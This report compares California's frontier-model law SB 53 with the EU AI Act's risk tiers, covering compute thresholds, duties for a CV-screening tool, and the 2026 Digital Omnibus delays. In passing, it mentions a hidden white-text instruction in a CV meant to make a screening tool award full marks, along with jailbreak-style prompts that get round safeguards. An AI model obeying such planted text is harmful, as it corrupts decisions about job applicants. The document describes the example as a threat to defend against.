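# Narrow regulation of frontier AI models compared with comprehensive risk-tiered AI laws

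## Two ways to decide what an AI law covers

A law on artificial intelligence can attach its duties to a model, the trained program behind a product such as a chatbot, and to the firm that made it. It can instead attach them to a use, the task that someone gives an AI system, such as ranking job applicants or helping police identify a suspect. California took the first approach in 2025 with SB 53, which covers the makers of the most powerful models. The European Union mainly took the second in its AI Act of 2024, though the Act also has a chapter on models. As a result, a company that one law regulates closely may have no duties under the other.

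The *developer*, called the *provider* in EU law, is the firm that builds an AI model or system and puts it on the market. The *deployer* is the firm or public body that uses an AI system in its own work, such as a bank that uses one to score borrowers. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, such as translating, writing code and answering medical questions, and other firms can build it into their products.

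A *frontier law* puts duties only on the developers of frontier models, and only for very large harms. In US state bills, "very large" means upwards of 50 or 100 deaths, or more than a billion dollars of damage, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of frontier rules up to June 2026. A *risk-tiered law* sorts AI systems into *tiers* by the risk of their use and sets heavier duties for the higher tiers. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) describes the EU's version as banning a few practices such as social scoring, placing most of the duties on high-risk uses, requiring chatbots mainly to disclose that they are AI, and adding no new duties for the rest.

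### Measuring a model by its training

A frontier law needs a test for which models count, preferably one that a developer can apply before the model exists. Most legislators have settled on the amount of computation used in training, measured in FLOP (arithmetic operations on numbers with a decimal point). A *compute threshold* is the amount above which a legal duty applies. The EU's threshold is 10^25 FLOP (a 1 with 25 zeros), above which the law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", the EU term for large-scale risks from the most capable models. California's is 10^26, ten times as high. Neither threshold marks a known point at which models become dangerous. Chun and colleagues write that negotiators reportedly chose 10^25 as a middle ground between 10^24 and 10^26 because the European Parliament and the European Commission wanted different numbers.

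For the large language models behind most chatbots there is a rule of thumb, which the European Commission (2025) includes in its guidelines for model providers:

training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and a token is a word or part of a word. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, explains where the 6 comes from. Running one token forward through the model takes about two operations per parameter. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, takes about four more.

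A model with 400 billion parameters and 40 trillion training tokens has an estimated training compute of 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13), or 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is nearly ten times the EU's threshold and 4 percent below California's. With 42 trillion tokens, the same model would exceed California's threshold too.

Erben and colleagues tested the formula on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and got 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6 percent below the 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula should count only those active parameters. The European Commission accepts any estimate that a provider believes to be accurate within 30 percent. An error of that size would not change the example model's status in Europe, but it could put the model on either side of California's threshold.

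A developer can also calculate training compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they run, their peak speed, and the share of that speed they reach. Nvidia's H100 chip peaks at 989 trillion operations per second, and the Commission's examples assume that training reaches half of the peak. At that rate, training the example model would take 25,000 H100s about 90 days.

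### The case for narrow laws

Few start-ups have 25,000 such chips, and much of the argument for frontier laws depends on this. A compute threshold covers only a handful of developers, who can afford lawyers and safety staff.

In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues made an early case for regulating frontier models. The large group came from universities, think tanks and AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They worried that a general-purpose model could, for example, help a non-expert make a biological weapon or carry out a catastrophic cyberattack. They argued that rules for particular sectors would leave part of this danger unaddressed. Developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and users keep finding new abilities after release. Safeguards fail because people look for prompts that get around them. Models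 can also spread beyond their developers' control. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers only, and within a week users had posted the weights (the full set of parameters) on several websites.

These points explain why the group wanted duties to start during development. A hospital regulator can supervise hospitals but has no authority over a criminal who downloads a model, and by the time that person's actions show up in statistics, the damage may be irreparable. Anderljung and colleagues wanted to cover only models whose harms could be so serious that remedies after the fact would be insufficient. In 2023 they conceded that no existing model appeared to meet this demanding standard. That concession now looks dated, because in April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its model Mythos, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities across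 major operating systems on its own. According to CSIS, that episode led a deregulatory White House to consider government review of models before release.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a tougher frontier bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 and asked three scholars to lead a study of what should come next. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) took no position on any bill, but its reasoning favours a narrow law. It warns of severe and "potentially irreversible harms", while noting that experts disagree on how likely they are. It recommends obligations in proportion to risk, so that firms have the resources to comply. Its first priority is transparency, which includes published safety practices, protection for whistleblowers, outside evaluation, and reports when something goes wrong.

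They are noticeably less enthusiastic about thresholds than the lawmakers who followed. They grant that training computation is easy to estimate early, but point out that it doesn't reflect how widely people use a model or for what. Better algorithms also get more ability out of the same number of operations, so the models that fall below a fixed threshold become more capable each year. They would use computation, if at all, as a quick first filter, followed by closer scrutiny.

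A month later, Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) proposed a law covering only the largest developers. The company gave example cut-offs of about $100 million in annual revenue, or about $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. Each covered firm would have to publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses and limits severe risks, and lying about following the framework would be illegal.

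Anthropic has an obvious interest here, because it builds frontier models and helped to outline the regulation it is subject to. It wrote that the required document would be similar to the policy it already had, so such a law would require little new work from it but would oblige less careful rivals to catch up. It later endorsed SB 53, which covers it, and praised that law for sparing smaller companies. This interest doesn't make Anthropic's argument wrong, and the company has since proposed something less comfortable for itself. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, includes a proposal to give governments legal authority to block or deter dangerous deployments.

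Anthropic and the California scholars also disagree about cut-offs based on company size. Bommasani and colleagues caution against them because a small firm can build a powerful model, as China's DeepSeek did, and a large company in another industry may only be experimenting with AI. Anthropic would presumably answer that it proposed using revenue and spending alongside computing power and test results.

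*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 will exceed 10^26. One developer can account for many of these models, so the number of covered firms could still stay small, but a fixed threshold would cover a growing number of models. For this reason, Erben and colleagues, who think thresholds work best for picking out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, advised the EU to raise its threshold to 10^26.

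Cheap training would be a deeper problem. Anderljung and colleagues admit that their scheme partly relies on capable models staying expensive to build. If millions of people could build one, they write, more effort might have to go into regulating how people use models and defending against dangerous uses. This is a large concession, because the other camp already wanted to regulate use.

### The case for sorting by use

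Supporters of risk-tiered laws start from the situations in which most people encounter AI, such as when an employer screens their application, a lender decides on their loan, a school assesses their child or a police force runs their face through a database. The European Parliament pressed for this view. Chun and colleagues recount that the AI Act began as product-safety law and that Parliament added a fundamental-rights agenda, against pressure from the Commission.

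The harm in these cases has little to do with model size. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that consequential predictions about people often come from small, simple models. One of their examples is a tool from the health-software company Epic that hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It missed two thirds of the cases. Such a tool would fall far below any compute threshold in force or under discussion.

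Discrimination works the same way. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model that learns from old administrative records can reproduce their bias, or concentrate its errors on groups that already struggle to get public services. A reviewer who can overrule the output, an explanation, and a way to challenge the result would help the people affected. Only the deployer can provide most of these, since the developer of a general-purpose model may not know that a welfare office is using it.

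Surprisingly, Anderljung and colleagues make one of the better arguments for this side. They write that whether a model's action is harmful may depend almost entirely on context that nobody can see during development. For example, the same copywriting skill can serve a company newsletter or a propaganda campaign. If they are right, checking the model alone will always miss some harms.

Supporters of the two approaches have different wrongdoers in mind. Use-based rules work well for deployers such as employers, banks and police forces, which are easy to locate and have legal departments to help them comply. The rules work poorly against terrorists and hostile governments, the users Anderljung and colleagues had in mind.

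The drawback of the broader approach is that it places duties on many more firms, some of them small. Each company has to work out which tier its system belongs in, and may spend money doing so only to find that it has no duties. Chun and colleagues observe that the EU's general rules look coherent from a distance, but that applying their abstract language to very different situations is hard.

### Existing law and resilience

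Some people would give neither kind of statute the main role, partly because they think existing law can address AI harms. Laws against employment discrimination apply whether a manager or a program made the decision, and a medical regulator may judge a medical tool better than a new AI office could. The United Kingdom relies on existing sectoral regulators, as Prabhakar and colleagues note, and much of the US federal approach relies on existing agency powers. Bommasani and colleagues also argue that addressing AI harms does not necessarily require AI-specific authority, though they would have agencies look for gaps.

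The rest of the case concerns resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, whatever model was involved. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor made resilience their overarching approach to catastrophic risk. They warned that drastic measures against a feared superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary, though transformative, technology. In November 2026 they took the idea further in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, written with Rishi Bommasani, a lead writer of the California study (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). The three expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they argue that making models safe or keeping them out of the wrong hands cannot be enough. They call resilience the most neglected of the possible responses to AI.

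They say institutions need serious reform, and they criticise people who treat today's organisations and rules as fixed. They also do not reject other safeguards.

The weakness of this position is that no one is obviously responsible for resilience. A developer can breach a duty to publish a safety framework, but it is hard to say who is in breach when a country's hospitals cannot withstand a cyberattack. Existing law mostly applies after the harm, and often only if a victim finds out that software was involved. That may be tolerable for a rejected job applicant, but it is a poor way to deal with the irreversible harms that frontier laws are meant to prevent.

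### Harm, burden and enforcement

Comparing laws this different requires asking the same questions of each: which harms it covers, whom it burdens, and whether anyone can enforce it. The arguments above mostly concern harm and burden, and enforcement gets less attention than it should. Bommasani and colleagues give a cautionary example from New York, where an earlier AI rule let the regulated firms decide for themselves whether it covered them. Widespread "null compliance" followed, because firms could conclude that they were out of scope and outsiders had no good way to check whether they were right.

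Frontier laws have some advantage on this point. Large training runs need large computing clusters, and Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators could keep a database of those clusters and their owners, or get usage data from cloud companies. They add that thorough checking would probably require new legal powers or international agreements. For a law about uses, the equivalent would be a list of every employer, lender and school that uses software to assess people.

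## The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk uses

Most duties in the EU's AI Act fall on the firms that sell software for assessing people. These firms must enter each high-risk system in an EU database, but the Act does not try to list everyone who uses such software. The Act's effect therefore depends heavily on which risk tier a system belongs to and whether the provider classifies it correctly.

*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), from the law firm Osborne Clarke, gives the Act's current wording with the July 2026 changes marked. The Act excludes military uses and pure scientific research. It covers a firm in Texas whose tool scores applicants for a job in Madrid, because the output is used in the EU.

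### Sorting a system into a tier

The top tier is a list of bans. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview page, counts nine banned practices, eight of which have been illegal since February 2025:

- manipulating people in ways that cause significant harm
- exploiting weaknesses that come from age, disability or poverty
- social scoring
- predicting from someone's personality alone that they will commit a crime
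- building face databases by scraping the internet or CCTV
- inferring emotions at work or in schools
- using biometric data to deduce traits such as religion or sexual orientation
- live facial recognition by police in public places

The ninth ban, on AI-made intimate images without consent and on child abuse material, took effect on 2 December 2026.

Some of these bans have exceptions. Police may use live facial recognition to find a missing person or to locate a suspect in certain serious crimes, if national law allows it and a judge or independent authority approves. In an emergency, they can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. Emotion recognition at work remains legal for medical or safety reasons. A tool that reads CVs clearly falls outside the bans, but a video-interview feature that scored applicants' enthusiasm from their faces would probably be illegal.

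A system that passes this check can be high-risk by either of two routes. The first is through product-safety law. Annex I of the Act lists EU laws on products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is one of these products, or a safety component of one, and the product law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. The 2026 amendments narrowed the meaning of "safety component". Software that only makes a lift more convenient or efficient doesn't count, unless its failure would endanger someone. For cars, aircraft and (since the amendments) machinery, the AI requirements come through those products' own laws instead.

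An AI system can also be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III. The annex covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. It lists particular uses within each area. The Commission gives CV-sorting software as an example under employment.

Whether a system is high-risk depends on the purpose its provider intends, as stated in the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents. The Commission published draft guidelines on this in May 2026, three months after its legal deadline. According to a summary in Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, a system can be high-risk before anyone has used it, and leaving the final decision to a human doesn't change its tier. A provider also can't avoid the high-risk tier by splitting one system into several parts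 that look harmless.

The Act exempts systems on the Annex III list that play only a minor role. These are systems that perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a human has already finished, look for patterns in past decisions without replacing the human assessment, or do preparatory work. A program that converts CVs into a common layout might qualify. But the exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. In EU data-protection law, profiling means automatically evaluating someone from their personal data, for example to predict how they will perform at work, so a tool that ranks job applicants cannot be exempt.

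Providers decide for themselves whether they are exempt, much as firms did under the New York rule that led to "null compliance". As a partial safeguard, a provider that considers its listed system exempt must write down why, show the reasoning to the authorities if they ask, and still register the system in the EU database. The law firm Cooley reports that the Commission wanted to drop the registration requirement, but Parliament and the member states kept it in a shorter form. Outsiders can therefore see which firms have claimed the exemption, though a firm that ignores the Act altogether won't appear in the database.

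The tier below high-risk consists of transparency duties. People must be able to tell when they are talking to a chatbot, deployers must disclose deepfakes, and image and text generators must mark their output in a form that software can detect. These duties depend on what a system does, so they can also apply to high-risk systems.

Everything else, such as a spam filter or the opponents in a video game, carries almost no new duties. The exception is a mild duty to take measures to support AI literacy among staff, which applies to every provider and deployer outside private life. Before July 2026, they had to do their best to ensure a "sufficient level" of AI literacy. General-purpose models have their own rules in a separate chapter.

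### One CV-screening tool, duty by duty

Suppose a ten-person firm sells a tool that reads CVs and scores each applicant from 0 to 100 for a particular vacancy. The firm trained it on several years of job applications and recruiters' decisions on them. The tool is high-risk because it is used to evaluate job applicants, and it doesn't qualify for the exemption because it profiles people. If the firm launches it after 2 December 2027, all of the following applies.

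The firm must start with risk management and continue it for as long as the tool is in use. It lists the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from predictable misuse. The list might include the tool giving low scores to people with career breaks, who are more often women, and recruiters rejecting everyone who scores below 60 without opening their CVs. The firm should remove risks through design where it can, add controls where it can't, and deal with the rest through instructions and training. It must also test the tool against measures it chose beforehand. The remaining risk has to be "acceptable", but the Act sets no numerical threshold for this.

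The training data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The firm has to know where the data came from, look for bias that could lead to illegal discrimination, and correct what it finds. Past hiring decisions are a problematic source because they may reflect recruiters' preference for men. The data also has to suit the setting where the tool will be used, so CVs from French banks may be unsuitable for a tool the firm sells to Polish hospitals.

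To check whether the tool is biased against an ethnic minority, the firm needs to know some applicants' ethnicity, which EU law treats as specially protected data. The Act lets the firm use such data only where strictly necessary, and only if synthetic or anonymous data would not work. The firm must restrict access to the data, share it with no one else, and delete it after correcting the bias.

Before the first sale, the firm writes technical documentation showing how the tool meets each requirement, and keeps it available for ten years. The tool must log events automatically so that someone can later work out, for example, which version scored an applicant and when. The firm keeps the logs it controls for at least six months.

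Human oversight depends largely on a system's design. A recruiter must be able to understand a hiring tool's limits, interpret its scores, disregard or reverse them, and stop the tool. The Act mentions automation bias, people's tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. If a screen shows the top ten applicants and hides the other 200 behind a menu, few recruiters would overrule the ranking, even though they could.

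The tool must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the instructions for use must state that level and how the firm measured it. Accuracy is hard to measure because nobody finds out how a rejected applicant would have performed in the job. The firm will probably measure how often the tool agrees with recruiters instead, and a tool can score well on that by copying their prejudices. The tool must also resist manipulation, for example by an applicant who hides an instruction to award full marks in white text in a CV.

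The firm also needs a quality management system, meaning written procedures on 13 required subjects, including testing, data handling and managers' responsibilities. That is a lot of work for ten people. The original Act offered a simplified version only to microenterprises, which the EU defines as having fewer than ten staff, so this firm would not have qualified. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, extends the option to all small and medium-sized firms that have no partner or linked companies.

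The firm carries out the conformity assessment for this tool itself. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems may currently need an outside assessor. The firm also signs a declaration of conformity, applies the CE mark (which indicates that a product meets EU rules) and registers the tool in the database. A careless firm could do all of this and still sell a biased tool that nobody independent had checked.

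After the sale, the firm follows a monitoring plan to collect evidence of how the tool performs in practice. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish a template for these plans. If the firm has reason to think the tool breaks the rules, it must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and tell its customers. It must also report serious incidents to the authorities. These include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so illegal discrimination by the tool should count even if nobody is physically hurt.

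Breaking these rules can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, according to another Mondaq article on the guidelines. For smaller firms, the limit is the lower of the two figures, so a small firm with a turnover of €1 million could be fined at most €30,000.

### What the employer must do

The employer that buys the tool has fewer obligations. According to Steptoe's *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024), it must follow the instructions for use, assign a competent person to oversee the tool and support that person, maintain the quality of the input data, and monitor how the tool works. If a risk appears, the employer must suspend use and inform those concerned.

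Under the European Commission's text of *Article 26*, an employer must also inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before it uses a high-risk system at work. The law firm Taylor Wessing lists a further duty to inform anyone subject to a decision involving high-risk AI, which would cover outside applicants. The employer may also have to carry out a data protection impact assessment, an analysis of privacy risks under existing EU law. Public authorities must also register their use of a high-risk system.

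This division of work makes sense, because the employer can't retrain the model and the firm can't see what happens in each hiring meeting. But it leaves the employer heavily dependent on the firm's paperwork. If the instructions overstate the tool's accuracy, the employer may do everything required of it and still reject good applicants.

An employer can also become a provider unintentionally. For example, a personnel department might use a general chatbot to rank job applicants, although the chatbot's maker never offered it for that purpose. The employer has then changed the system's purpose to a high-risk one and can take on the provider's duties. The maker would normally have to cooperate by supplying documents and technical access, but it can avoid this by clearly stating beforehand that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. The employer could then have the provider's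 longer list of duties and very little help in meeting them.

### Late standards and the Digital Omnibus

The Act uses terms such as "appropriate", "acceptable" and "sufficiently representative", which are hard for the ten-person firm to apply. The firm might decide that equally qualified men and women should reach the shortlist at rates no more than five percentage points apart, but the Act doesn't specify whether that gap is small enough.

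Technical standards are supposed to settle questions like this. The Commission asks the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to turn the Act's requirements into specifications that an engineer can follow. Once the Commission has published a reference to a finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard gets a "presumption of conformity", which means the authorities assume that it meets the requirements the standard covers. The provider then no longer has to defend its own interpretation of the vague terms in those requirements.

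This gives the standards bodies considerable influence over what the law means in practice. Their committees may have more effect on how strict the Act is for a CV tool than anything Parliament voted for. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked for more openness about the standards bodies' work, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

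The standards were not ready as the original deadline of 2 August 2026 approached. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay in a package that became the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge, denied that the EU was backing down. She wanted standards, specifications and guidelines to exist before the duties applied, according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline.

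Late standards are only part of the explanation. In *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original Act, points out that standards are voluntary and that a firm can show compliance in other ways. Caroli gives more weight to delays in the member states, many of which had not finished setting up the national authorities that the Act needs for enforcement. The European Parliament and Council give both reasons in the amending law's preamble. Caroli is right that the law doesn't require firms to use standards, but a ten-person firm without one has to invent its own method and hope that a regulator later accepts it. A large company can pay lawyers to reduce that risk.

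The main dates are now as follows.

| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| The first eight bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Disclosure of chatbots and deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marking, for generators already on sale by 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems by listed use (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
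| High-risk systems by product law (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Some of the relief for smaller firms is real, though modest. The Commission will produce a short form for the technical documentation, and outside assessors must accept it. The amending law also creates a "small mid-cap" class for companies that have outgrown the definition of a medium-sized firm but still need help. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the limits as fewer than 750 staff, with turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. These companies also get the short form and the lower cap on fines. Makers of regulated products may benefit from standards that cover both the AI Act and their own product law.

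The Act kept its structure. Annex III covers the same uses as before, and the CV firm still has nearly all the same duties.

### Systems sold before the deadline

A firm that launches its CV tool early enough may never have to meet the high-risk rules, because Article 111 applies them to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the new date. The European Parliament and Council specify that this test applies to the type and model of system, not to each copy. If the firm lawfully sells one copy in November 2027, it can keep selling the same version to a thousand other employers in 2029 without a conformity assessment.

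The exemption covers the "operators" of such a system, a term that includes deployers, so those thousand employers would also be exempt from the Act's high-risk duties, including the duty to tell staff about the tool. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. The Act's bans apply regardless of when a system went on sale.

The original Act contained a version of this rule, but the delay gave firms another 16 months to use it. Soares (2026), in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, collected warnings about this in April, before the final vote. Caroli used hiring software as an example of a system that could stay outside the Act indefinitely. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, thought firms had an incentive to launch the riskiest systems early, because those have the most duties to avoid. Bram Vranken of Corporate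 Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, expected some companies to rush products out to avoid compliance costs.

It is too early to know whether the predicted rush will happen. The case for Article 111 is that a firm that followed the law when it launched a product shouldn't have to rebuild it because the law changed. Software also tends to change often, and a firm that replaces the model inside its CV tool would probably lose the exemption. Employers may demand compliant tools anyway, and discrimination and privacy laws apply to old software too.

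Still, cautious firms have a bad incentive to leave old models alone, because the law doesn't settle how large a change must be to count as significant. Even a change that made the tool fairer could trigger every duty described above if it altered the design enough. The ten-person firm might save a lot of money by launching in November 2027 and then changing as little as possible.

### Does the Act weigh risk against benefit?

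Some legal scholars object more fundamentally that the tiers account for risks but not benefits. People accept risks for the sake of benefits, so these scholars think a law presented as proportionate should account for both. They argue that the Act puts a use in the high-risk tier because of the harm it might do, regardless of what society loses if firms decide not to offer it.

The best example is in medicine, where a neural network whose workings nobody can fully explain may diagnose a disease more accurately than a simpler system that a doctor can follow. EU medical-device law lets a manufacturer argue that the gain in accuracy outweighs the risk. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for their users to interpret the output, and has no equally clear provision for this argument. The same scholars doubt the evidence behind the list of high-risk uses. Lawmakers never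 explained how they chose it, and several entries look like products of political bargaining.

The Act leaves some room to consider a system's benefits. When the Commission considers adding a use to Annex III, it must take into account how large and how likely the benefits are. The requirements are also flexible. A provider has to make its system "sufficiently" transparent and reduce risk to an "acceptable" level, and a regulator could consider the benefits when interpreting both words. A provider can still sell a high-risk system, such as an accurate diagnostic system, if it meets the requirements.

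This is only a partial answer, because benefit is one of 11 factors the Commission considers, and the original list of uses didn't go through that process. The CV firm can't leave the high-risk tier by showing that its tool finds good candidates whom human recruiters overlook, even if that benefit outweighs the tool's mistakes.

The objection is convincing for medical devices but much weaker for most of Annex III, where the Act mainly protects people's rights. Health risks and benefits often fall on the same patient, who can consent to the trade-off. In hiring, the employer benefits from a faster shortlist, while rejected applicants are harmed by its errors. Saving recruiters time also doesn't justify using a tool that illegally discriminates against disabled applicants.

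### More time, but much the same burden

Legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo criticises the 2026 changes to the Act in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026). She had hoped they would reform the Act's requirements but found that they mostly changed its deadlines. She thinks the Act's problems lie in its design, so a firm that didn't know how to comply in 2026 may be just as confused when the new deadline arrives.

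She gives several reasons. The standards are meant to work across fields as different as healthcare, policing and education, and wording that suits one may be nearly useless in another. Products covered by several EU laws need assessors qualified in all of them, and there are few. She accepts that the amendments simplify the procedure, but doubts this will help much without more assessors. She adds that complicated rules favour whoever has the most lawyers and time, and she doesn't think unclear rules protect fundamental rights any better.

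Defenders of the Act answer that its burden falls on few firms. The Commission says that most AI systems pose little or no risk, so most firms need only take the literacy measures and perhaps put a notice on a chatbot. This is a fair reply to the claim that the EU regulates all software heavily, but firms in the high-risk tier still bear the burden, and some firms have to pay for legal advice to find out whether they are in that tier.

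The example firm's case supports Raposo's main point. The amendments give the firm a shorter form and simpler procedures, but it still has to manage risk, check its data and prove its accuracy, under requirements worded much the same as before. The shortage of assessors doesn't affect it, because it assesses itself. The delay will help the firm very little unless a usable standard appears well before December 2027.

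### Regulatory sandboxes

Raposo was also disappointed by the Act's regulatory sandboxes, which are meant for firms with this kind of uncertainty. In a sandbox, a firm develops and tests a new system for a limited time under a regulator's supervision, following a plan they have both agreed. The firm might try the CV tool on real vacancies and learn whether the regulator accepts its bias tests before selling it. Every member state must have at least one sandbox running, alone or with other countries, by 2 August 2027, a year later than first planned.

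Firms get limited benefits in return. A firm that follows the plan in good faith is safe from administrative fines, but it remains liable for any harm it causes. Raposo notes that firms get no tax relief or similar reward, and doubts that many will volunteer for such close scrutiny in exchange for little more than advice.

She also worries about overlap with privacy law, since a sandbox may reuse personal data collected for another purpose. Taylor Wessing reports that the EU's data-protection bodies had asked for privacy regulators to take part directly in supervising the EU-level sandbox. The final law partly meets this request by requiring national authorities to involve privacy regulators whenever a sandbox uses personal data, and requiring the Commission to write detailed rules on their role. It is still unclear how the two sets of rules on reusing data fit together.

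The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, may set up an EU-level sandbox, but only for systems that the Office itself supervises. These are mostly systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model, and systems inside very large online platforms or search engines. If the Office sets up the sandbox, it must give smaller firms priority, but a ten-person firm that builds its CV tool on another company's model would not normally qualify unless a large jobs platform had integrated the tool.

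Article 111 also makes the national sandboxes less attractive. Sandbox testing happens before a system goes on the market, so it doesn't count as a sale. A firm that spends autumn 2027 testing its CV tool with a regulator and launches it in January 2028 will have to meet every high-risk duty. A rival that skips the testing and sells its first copy in November 2027 won't have to meet any until it significantly changes the design.

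## Model rules inside broad laws: the EU and South Korea

The ten-person firm might well build its CV tool on a language model from OpenAI or from Mistral, a French developer. Two parts of the AI Act would then apply to one product. The firm has until December 2027 to meet the high-risk rules, while the company that trained the model has had its own duties since August 2025, whatever its customers do with the model. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, also combines rules for uses with rules for powerful models. A legislature can therefore adopt both approaches in one statute, but the EU and South Korea have given them very different weight, and South Korea's model rules may not yet apply to anyone.

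### Duties for every general-purpose model

Most of the EU's rules for AI models concern paperwork. According to CSIS, they start to apply at 10^23 FLOP of training compute, a hundredth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

The European Commission's text of *Article 53* requires every provider to keep technical documentation on how it trained, tested and evaluated its model, and to give this to the AI Office on request. The provider must also give firms that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and can't do. It must adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes identifying and respecting copyright owners' opt-outs from data mining. It must also publish a summary of the training content, using the AI Office's template.

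The CV firm most needs the information for builders, because it can't describe its tool's limits without knowing the model's. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence with public weights don't have to supply this information or prepare the technical documentation, but they still need the copyright policy and the training summary.

Many firms fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own data, but they don't usually take on the original developer's duties by doing so. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only in exceptional cases.

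None of this requires anyone to judge whether a model is dangerous. That duty starts with systemic risk.

### The presumption of systemic risk

Under the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, a model poses systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which evaluators can establish with benchmarks and other technical tools. Training computation above 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that a model has them, although people often describe this threshold as the EU's legal definition of a dangerous model. The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary law, without reopening the whole statute. So far it hasn't followed Erben and colleagues' advice to raise the threshold to 10^26.

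A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Since a developer can calculate training computation from its plans, the notice may be due before training has finished. The provider can argue at the same time that its model is an exception, but the European Commission's text of *Article 52* requires it to show that the model's specific characteristics keep it from presenting systemic risks. If the arguments aren't well enough supported, the Commission rejects them and the model keeps its status. Technology's Legal Edge (2025), a law-firm blog, adds that the case has to rest on the model's capabilities, so a company can't qualify for an exception because it is small or has few customers.

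The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* reproduces the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the amount of computation and the number of users. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

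This power answers part of Bommasani and colleagues' complaint that training computation doesn't reflect how widely people use a model. It also helps regulators cover efficient models, such as the cheaper ones that followed DeepSeek's R1. New York's legislators tried to cover such models by writing "distillation" (training a small model on a larger one's output) into an early version of their bill, then dropped it. CSIS points out that naming one technique leaves a gap as soon as developers find another. The EU's solution is more flexible, but a start-up whose model was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP can't be sure that the heavier rules will never apply to it.

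CSIS cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI, which in May 2026 tracked three models above 10^26 FLOP and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. On those figures, the EU's threshold of 10^25 covers about six times as many models as a threshold of 10^26 would. The true counts are probably higher, since developers rarely disclose their training computation.

Open release does not exempt a model from the rules at this level. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, at roughly 4 × 10^25 FLOP, is over the threshold even though anyone can download it. Meta released it in 2024, however, and models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025).

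According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model against cyberattacks and physical theft. The Act describes these duties broadly and leaves the detail to a code of practice. CSIS says this is because generative AI was too new for legislators to set specific measures in law.

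### What a signatory writes, sends and publishes

Independent experts wrote the code in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk and contains ten commitments (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*). Markus Anderljung, who led the 2023 paper arguing for frontier regulation, was a vice-chair of one of the working groups, so some of the same people have worked on both kinds of law.

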